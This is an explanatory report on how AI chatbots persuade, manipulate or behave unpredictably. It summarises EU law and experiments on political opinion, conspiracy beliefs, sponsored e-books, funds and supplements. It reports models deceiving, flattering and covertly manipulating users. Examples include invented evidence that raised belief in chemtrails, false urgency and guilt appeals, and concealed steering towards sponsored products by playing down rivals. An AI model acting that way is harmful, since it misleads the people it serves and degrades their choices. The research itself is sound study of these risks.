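# Harms from persuasive or unpredictable AI chatbots and agents

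## Persuasion, manipulation and unpredictable behaviour defined

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. An AI agent runs on the same kind of model but also uses software tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Companies sell chatbots and agents for many uses, including shopping, coding and companionship. Users of companion apps treat the chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant.

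AI chatbots and agents can harm people even when they are far from general intelligence. A chatbot can influence a person by talking them into a bad decision or wearing down their ability to decide. Chatbots and agents can also behave erratically, so that a request that worked yesterday produces a false answer or a deleted folder today.

### The layers of a deployed system

When a supplement shop puts a chatbot on its website, the customer sees a chat window, but at least five parts determine what happens in it.

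The lowest level is the model. A system can pick up manipulative techniques simply because its training data contain many examples of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers commonly ask people to rate answers and then adjust the model towards those that score well. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can teach a model to project false confidence and hand out praise. Both habits contribute to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

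The shop writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers normally never see. One line in it can make a neutral chatbot promote the house brand. The interface can also influence customers through the chatbot's name and face, the order of the products, the warnings and the "buy" button. El-Sayed and colleagues list human names, first-person pronouns and human-like faces among the features that lead people to attribute human qualities to a chatbot, which makes manipulation more likely to work. If the chatbot also has tools to charge a card or set up a monthly order, its mistakes can take effect without a human acting on them.

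Who is to blame for a chatbot's behaviour, and who can fix it, depends on whether the behaviour comes from the prompt or the model. The shop can rewrite its prompt the same day, but it cannot retrain the model. That has to be done by the developer, who may not know what the shop's prompt contains.

### What "narrow" means

"Narrow AI" used to mean a system that could do one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. Hardly any current chatbots fit that description, since the model behind a chatbot that advises on supplements can probably also write code and draft a tenancy agreement. The term still makes sense if it describes the job rather than the model, so that a narrow system is one that an operator deploys for a limited role and whose harms do not depend on general intelligence.

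The role seems to matter in its own right, though those who would drop the word have a point. The boundary of the role is often just a few sentences in a system prompt, and broad ability does contribute to some of the harms. A fluent model that adapts to each reply, for example, sells better than a scripted one. But a chatbot can press a customer with a false deadline without any grand plan. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a single general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, investment and health. The model's success at changing minds in one of these areas did not predict its success in the others.

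### Five forms of influence

The health task in that study serves as a running example. Participants believed they were trying out a health platform. Those who chose sleep as their concern compared two fictitious supplements, a fast one that could leave them groggy in the morning and a slower one that carried less risk. The chatbot had instructions to favour one of them. Suppose a shop has set its chatbot to sell the fast one.

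Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence that the person can examine. For example, a chatbot selling a sleep supplement explains that it works on the first night, gives the source for that claim, mentions the grogginess it causes and asks whether the customer drives to work early. If the customer then buys it, they have examined the argument and accepted it.

Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. A sales chatbot might tell a customer that an offer ends in ten minutes, or dwell on what another bad night's sleep might do to their heart. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, and does so in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision.

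Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief, as when a chatbot cites a clinical trial that never took place. Much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, a chatbot may manipulate an anxious insomniac by presenting a frightening but accurate statistic at two in the morning.

Coercion openly forces a choice, through threats or by removing the alternatives, whereas manipulation is usually hidden. A chatbot coerces a customer if it threatens to delete their sleep records unless they subscribe. Nudging changes how options are presented but leaves them all available, for instance by listing one supplement first or ticking its box in advance.

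The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation, yet the 2024 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, lists defaults and decoy options among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. A chatbot can also mix the forms in one reply, citing sound trial data while shaming the customer about their weight. El-Sayed and colleagues class even a valid argument as manipulation in disguise if it uses jargon the listener cannot follow.

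Intent is the harder problem because a common philosophical definition requires the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly, and it is unclear what either word means for a language model. The 2024 definition mostly avoids this problem because it is based on an output's likely effect on the reader. That seems the right choice for software, though someone still has to judge which effects are likely.

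### Method and result

Process harm is the wrong that a manipulative method does in itself, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the method succeeds. Either can occur without the other. The chatbot could cause outcome harm without process harm by giving honest, relevant reasons for the fast supplement without knowing that the customer takes a medicine that reacts badly with it. It could cause process harm without outcome harm by frightening a heavy smoker into quitting, which infringes the smoker's autonomy slightly but may lengthen their life.

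El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to the process of persuasion because its outcomes depend heavily on context. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is underweight. The researchers also argue that manipulative methods tend to cause bad outcomes, since people make worse choices when their judgement is impaired. A sceptic could answer that a failed attempt at manipulation does little or no harm.

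Testing that link requires separate measurements of propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Roughly a third of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model that had a similar hidden goal but no explicit instructions to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive.

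In the public-policy conversations, a second language model checked the replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies written under explicit orders and 8.8% of those written without them. Yet across the studies, the chatbot often changed beliefs and behaviour to a similar degree with or without the orders. Exceptions included the supplement task, where explicit orders led more people to reverse their preference. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, and maligning other groups with more, but the chatbot may have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting.

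A count of manipulative replies is a poor measure of harm. The efficacy score also does not measure how many people the model manipulated, because it counts every shift in the intended direction, including shifts caused by good arguments.

### A map of the harms

The map in El-Sayed and colleagues is the fullest list of the harms themselves. Its examples are mostly short scenarios, a few of which are supported by news reports.

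- Economic: a mental health chatbot advises a user to avoid public places to keep anxiety down, and the user ends up quitting their job.
- Physical: a user follows a model's incorrect treatment plan and never gets effective care.
- Psychological: a chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then does not look for professional help.
- Political: a voting-advice chatbot steers a user to a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values.
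- Privacy: an AI talks someone into giving away passwords or the answers to security questions.
- Autonomy: people lean on an AI for decisions about work and relationships until they lose the skill, or the inclination, to decide for themselves.

The map also has environmental and sociocultural entries. The categories overlap. For example, a customer who replaces a prescribed drug with an expensive supplement could suffer both physical and financial harm. The map lists what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

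### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) sets four conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) applies a similar test to systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or particular social or economic circumstances, such as extreme poverty. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

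The European Commission guidelines are not binding, but they are the main guide to interpreting the text. Under their interpretation, a system that learned to manipulate in training can qualify even if no human intended it. Whether harm is "significant" depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the person is. A chatbot that encourages suicide clearly meets the threshold, but one whose advice leads to a bruise does not.

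Much manipulation falls below the Article 5 threshold. If the shop's chatbot invents a deadline to sell a harmless £20 jar, it clearly causes process harm, but Article 5 very probably does not apply. It might still not apply if the chatbot sold a million jars that way. The European Commission counts the number of people affected as relevant, but also wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Akbulut and colleagues worry about this situation, in which small individual harms add up to a large one for society.

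The rules also allow a companion app to use a human-like design to keep people engaged, as long as this is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b), although point (a) may still cover its exploitation. Incidental false statements, or hallucinations, may also be allowed if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. That allowance is weaker in sensitive settings such as health.

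In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, but left points (a) and (b) unchanged. The new bans have no significant-harm condition. For systems not intended to produce such material, the bans depend on whether design, training or user-facing functions make it a foreseeable and reproducible result, and whether the provider has adequate safeguards.

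Consumer law covers more of the small cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no significant-harm threshold. A practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, so the directive covers the invented deadline. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace that directive with a Digital Fairness Act. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal covers manipulative design (the "dark patterns" of shopping sites and apps) and AI agents that act on people's behalf. It is not yet law, and Parliament and Council had yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

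### Unpredictable behaviour

Unpredictable behaviour is variation in what a chatbot does that matters to the user and that the user cannot foresee. It can cause harm without any manipulation, and it is a different fault from being wrong on average.

Suppose two chatbots check supplements against a customer's medicines, and each is right 90% of the time. The first is always wrong about blood thinners, which make up a tenth of the questions, and always right about everything else. The second has a one-in-ten chance of error every time it answers any question. Let *p* be the chance of a correct answer to a given question on a single run. Average accuracy is the mean of *p* over all questions, which is 0.9 for both chatbots. The variation between runs is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for the first chatbot, because its *p* is always 0 or 1, and 0.09 for the second. If runs are independent,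 the second chatbot has an 18% chance of giving one right and one wrong answer when asked the same question twice, and about a 59% chance of giving five correct answers in a row.

An on-screen warning such as "Do not use this for blood thinners" can largely fix the first chatbot's problem. Without it, the chatbot's failures surprise users just as much as the second's do, so predictability depends partly on what the user knows. Users can't learn from a warning label which of the second chatbot's answers is the bad one, so that system needs to be made more consistent, or its answers need to be checked before anything irreversible happens.

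Variation can enter at every layer of an AI system. Models usually generate text partly at random, operators change prompts without notice, and a tool may return something different on each call. Average success rates don't show this variation, so researchers have begun to measure reliability separately.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method covers both influence and unpredictable behaviour. Automated tests show what a model writes, but not whether it succeeds in manipulating people. Experiments on people can show cause and effect, but researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm, which is one reason the supplements were fictitious. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The most serious outcomes appear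 in chat logs, clinics and courts, where users were not randomly assigned to a chatbot, so it is harder to establish what caused them.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single-conversation experiment | Does talking to this chatbot change beliefs or choices? | Whether the change lasts or does serious harm |
| Trial lasting weeks | Does regular use change mood, habits or dependence? | Rare harms, and effects over years |
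| Audit of a deployed product | What does the product do when a tester probes it? | How real users respond |
| Chat logs | What do users and chatbots write to each other in practice? | What would have happened without the chatbot |
| Clinical reports and lawsuits | Can a severe harm occur, and in what sequence? | How common it is, and often what caused it |
| Repeated-run test | Does the system do the same thing each time? | How much the variation costs users |
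| Incident records | Which failures have people noticed and reported? | The true rate, since nobody counts the unreported ones |

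## Experiments on political opinion and belief in a single conversation

Most experimental evidence on chatbot persuasion comes from online surveys in which a person talks to a model once, usually for less than 15 minutes. Many of these surveys concern politics, where a small shift in opinion across many voters can change the result of an election.

### The standard design

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 participants across three studies that used much the same procedure. The participants were UK adults recruited between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

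1. The participant reads statements of opinion on one of 707 political issues, rates their agreement from 0 to 100 and explains the rating in writing.
2. Software assigns the participant at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that does not have one. It also picks one of 19 models and a style of argument.
3. The model, which has instructions to win the participant over to a set position, chats with them for between two and ten turns. The average was seven turns, or nine minutes.
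4. The participant rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers compare the average final ratings of the two groups. The difference is the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the conversation, so the conversation must have caused any difference too large to be due to chance. The control group matters because people often answer a little differently the second time they see a question. If both groups start at 50, and the control group ends at 51 while the chatbot group ends at 60, the effect is 9 points, not 10. Fewer than 4% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that none of those people had changed their minds.

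### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, an advantage of 41%. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), but their US experiments were smaller and so less able to detect a three-point difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some of the GPT-4o participants after a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

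Model size increased persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model and the usual measure of its scale, went with a gain of 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. Among models that commercial developers had each post-trained differently, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

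Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than one point. Some models received the participant's first rating and written explanation, while others also drew on details such as age, education and party. This suggests that giving a chatbot personal data makes it only slightly more persuasive. Adapting to the listener may still matter, because a model without this data could still respond to whatever the participant typed.

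The team also trained a reward model, a model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points for open models, whose files anyone can download, and by about 0.63 points for commercial ones. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. People who want a persuasive chatbot can therefore build one without a large company's model or its safeguards.

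The style of argument mattered too. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while those told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Across the eight styles, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

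*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, but the AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

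In a follow-up, the researchers let the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them. They also tested a version of the AI that had to write at human speed and length. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted one only tied with them. Because the restriction reduced both speed and length, it is unclear which of the two gave the AI its advantage.

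### A worked example

Suppose that people who have not talked to a chatbot give an average rating of 45 to the statement that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. With the plain instruction, a typical model from the 2025 study would raise the average to 53.3 (45 + 8.34). With the instruction to use facts, it would raise it to 55.6 (45 + 10.60). Ten times the compute would add another 1.59 points, personal data 0.43, and a reward model about 0.63 for a commercial chatbot. Together with the instruction to use facts, these would raise the average by 13.25 points, to 58.3. If 36% to 42% of that effect lasted a month, the average would then be about 50, roughly five points higher than without the conversation.

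The sum assumes that the gains are additive, which may not be true. As a rough check, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. The actual effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

An average also doesn't show how many people change sides, because the same average can result from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

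### The price in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and had a model with web search score each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's. The model scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. Under the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. A participant in the first situation therefore read at least nine inaccurate claims, compared with about two in the second. Several of the other comparisons point the same way:

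| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Extra training on persuasive dialogues (Llama models) | +0.26, within chance | +4.89 |
| Order to make up information (largest Llama model) | −0.73, within chance | −2.51 |

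The last row suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. A model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to present good evidence. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pressed to keep producing facts runs out of sound ones. Participants still come away with the false claims, even if those claims were not what persuaded them.

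### Voters in real campaigns

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the method in live elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The researchers told the model to stay polite and factual and to fit its case to the participant's stated preferences. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, more than the average political advertisement achieves. About a third of the shift remained a month later. The shift was largest among participants who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters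 shifted 3.9 points towards Harris.

Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gaps before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland ranged from 6.3 to 9.8 points. These figures slightly overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because each compares two chatbots that push in opposite directions. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after the conversation than before it.

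The Canadian study partly supports the idea that chatbots persuade through facts. The chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised his stated vote by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. But removing facts made no clear difference to stated votes for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate in the first round. Vargiu and Nai also point out that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, in every country and despite the instruction to be truthful.

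### Conspiracy theories, down and up

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In trials that test this, participants describe a conspiracy theory, rate how strongly they believe it and then discuss it with a model that argues against it with evidence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) The size of the fall surprised those who thought that argument could not change conspiracy believers' minds.

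Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tried the same method in reverse. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and 91% of the theories turned out to be false. The model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. The study had no control group because earlier trials had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. The comparison between arguing for and arguing against is still valid because participants were randomly assigned.

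| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
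| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, then, truth had no built-in advantage. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, as the standard model complied with instructions to promote the theory about as often as the altered one. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this use, though the makers of the other models in the study had not done so.

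The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when the model followed its instructions, the effect was only 64% of that achieved by standard GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that falsehoods add nothing to persuasion. The difference in topics probably explains the conflict. Many true claims support either side of a dispute about nuclear power, but far fewer support the chemtrails theory, so a model that cannot invent evidence has fewer arguments to use.

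Some results were more encouraging. In the experiment without safeguards, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. After each promotional conversation, a model corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and belief dropped below its starting level. The chemtrails participant finished at 10%. However, that correction came within minutes and from a source that admitted the deception, and someone whom a chatbot misleads at home may never get one.

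Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. Costello and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post about their conspiracy theory. Talking people out of the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while talking them into it raised that share by at most 9 points, which could have been due to chance. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

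### From the survey to everyday life

All these experiments measure the effects of a conversation on a chosen topic once it has started. Outside a survey, somebody has to start that conversation and keep it going. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, though their participants stayed for seven turns on average when they could have left after two and still been paid. In an eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing covertly during everyday use changed opinion about a tenth as much as one assigned conversation. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. It is hard to tell how this affected the result, since a warning may make some people more guarded and others more willing to play along.

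These surveys also leave out rival messages. In a campaign, a voter who hears a chatbot's case for one candidate will soon hear the other side from advertisements, relatives and perhaps another chatbot. On the other hand, a survey may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be if people trust one they have used for months more than one they just started using.

Researchers usually measure the outcome as a number that participants type moments after the chat. Some participants may guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly. Costello and colleagues think this is a minor problem in online experiments, and point out that their participants changed their private beliefs without becoming much more willing to post about them. The effects that last for a month are harder to explain this way. The election studies did not measure actual votes, which Science Media Centre Spain lists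 among their limitations.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour by asking participants in the UK to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy style was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight styles.

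With only eight styles to compare, the correlation between the two outcomes is uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots changed preferences mostly among opponents and raised the intention to vote mostly among supporters. Studies that record only opinions may therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get sympathisers to act.

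A larger limitation is that persuasion is not always harmful. Like the efficacy scores of Akbulut and colleagues, these ratings include shifts caused by good arguments as well as bad ones. The results show that a model can change the opinion of a willing listener, but judging whether that is dangerous requires knowing what the model said.

### When facts manipulate

A model that makes 25 checkable claims in a nine-minute conversation makes one about every 22 seconds, and the participant has to read and write replies in the same time. Nobody can check claims at that rate, so even a large amount of evidence may not count as rational persuasion, if that means influence by reasons a person can examine. Costello and colleagues conclude that the listener's response doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, because claims that only look factual persuade as well as real facts.

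A defender could reply that a long newspaper article is just as dense and that few people would call it manipulative. The volume of information alone does not seem manipulative, at least when readers can set their own pace and look things up afterwards. The AI may have beaten the debaters because listeners had more good reasons to weigh or because they gave up weighing them, and the contest does not show which.

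False claims are an easier case. El-Sayed and colleagues judge an output by its likely effect on the reader. By that standard, a chatbot that makes many factual claims and gets 38% of them wrong is at least partly manipulative, even though its operator asked only for good evidence. The operator's intent matters again if they see the error rate and keep the instruction because it works.

A misleading argument made of true statements is the hardest case. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with them and 5.1 under the accuracy instruction. It could do this by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker checking each claim in such a conversation may find nothing to correct. David Rand, a co-author of this study and both of the large 2025 ones, also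 warns in an AIhub article that accurate claims can mislead by omission.

Every advocate leaves things out, so an omission should be judged mainly by whether the missing facts would change a sensible listener's conclusion and whether the listener knows to look for them. If a chatbot openly argues for nuclear power and mentions the low emissions but not the cost, a listener who knows it has taken a side can ask about the cost. If the operator presents the same chatbot as a neutral guide, the listener has no reason to ask. Operators are more tempted to do this when they have something to sell.

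## Experiments on purchases, money, health and personal advice

Companies have begun to sell advertising in chatbots. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT by early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". Google had put ads in its AI search summaries in 2024. Companies have a strong reason to sell ads because large models are expensive to run and their use has grown faster than revenue. The ads could also reach many shoppers, as the paper cites an estimate that about 23% of American consumers bought something with the help of AI in December 2025.

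An ad inside a chatbot's answer is harder for shoppers to ignore than an ad beside it, because the same model picks, describes and compares the products. Several experiments have tested this kind of influence by recording what people chose, and sometimes what they paid, as well as what they believed.

### Choosing an e-book

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so they were no better or worse on average than the rest. Shoppers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

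The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

| Version | Promotion of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Top of each results page, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the row of suggestions, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | Model has orders to talk the shopper into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
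| Chat, labelled persuasion | The same orders, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Model has orders to persuade without the shopper noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, since the 4.4-point gap between the two placement versions could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers made a large difference, with about 41 more out of every 100 choosing a sponsored book than if they had picked at random. The result was similar for all five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it does not seem to be a fault in one product. The experiment does not show that any company selling ads in a chatbot gives its model such instructions.

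Labels had less effect than the researchers expected. The 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices could be due to chance, although the margins of error also allow for a real reduction of up to about 12 points. This comparison is weaker than the others because the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants. Still, more than half of the shoppers chose a sponsored book even though they had been warned and could see the label. A label identifies the sponsored product, but shoppers still have to work out which parts of the description are sales talk.

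To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. A participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of shoppers noticed the open persuasion, but on average 80% of the books named by those who did were sponsored. The score of 35.1% in the labelled version looks surprisingly low, since the labels showed which books were sponsored. Some participants may have seen the labels but not considered labelled promotion a form of bias.

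### Why concealment costs sales

The models wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others and tied it to the shopper's tastes. They also played down the alternatives. A rival thriller might get one flat sentence, or a warning that the plot starts slowly. The models rarely made outright false claims about the books.

Playing down the alternatives seems to have mattered most. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Personal appeals also predicted that choice, though less strongly. Superlatives did not, perhaps because the model used them for nearly every sponsored book.

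A model told to hide its aim could not favor sponsored books as heavily in its descriptions, because an enthusiastic paragraph next to four dull sentences is easy to notice. Without that instruction, flat descriptions were 42 percentage points more common for ordinary books than for sponsored ones, but with it the gap was 8 points. The gap in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33, and the extra length of sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29.

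Concealment reduced persuasion by 20.5 points. Differences in tactics accounted for 11.8 of those points, and tactics, length and wording together accounted for over 90% of the reduction. These explanations are correlational because the model chose its tactics to suit each conversation. For example, a shopper who already liked the sound of a sponsored book may have drawn more enthusiasm from the model.

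Even with these limits, the concealed version won about 21 more shoppers in every 100 than chance would predict. Only 14.6% of its shoppers reported any steering. The published figures imply that 10% to 12% did so in the two placement versions, and they mostly named the wrong books. Concealed persuasion therefore raised little more suspicion than a shop with no sales talk, but the operator lost about half of the extra sales by concealing it.

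### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced participants, since people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar.

The test is weaker than that suggests. In every version, about two-thirds of participants preferred one dollar to a book that cost several, so most cannot have cared much about the book they picked. The result does suggest that persuaded shoppers valued their books no less than other shoppers did, as one would expect if sponsored books were as good as the rest. The persuasion may have caused process harm here with little outcome harm, but shoppers would lose more if a real sponsor paid to promote a worse or overpriced product.

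The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion version, which was roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell by 3.2 points in the chat with placement only and by 1.2 points in the search version, which could be chance. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Some of them may have been reacting to learning they were in a study of manipulation, rather than to the book.

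The participants never received their e-books, because the researchers ran into logistical problems and paid them the price of the books instead. This did not affect the participants' choices, because nobody knew about it until the data had been collected.

### Investments, policies and supplements

The nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues covered decisions with higher stakes than choosing a novel, though the sums were still small. They compared the one-sided cards with two versions of a model that had a hidden goal, one of which was instructed to manipulate people. In the finance task, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised its rival. The comparison therefore measures how much more persuasive the chatbot was than one-sided reading, not the chatbot's whole effect.

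After at least five exchanges with the model, or after the cards, participants gave their final view. They then had the chance to make two commitments, one of which cost money:

- On public policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- On finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus, £1 in the UK, on their chosen investment strategy. They expected the stake to double, hold its value or halve.
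- On health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

Like the supplements, the funds and campaign groups were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end. The participant counts in the paper give these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
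| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
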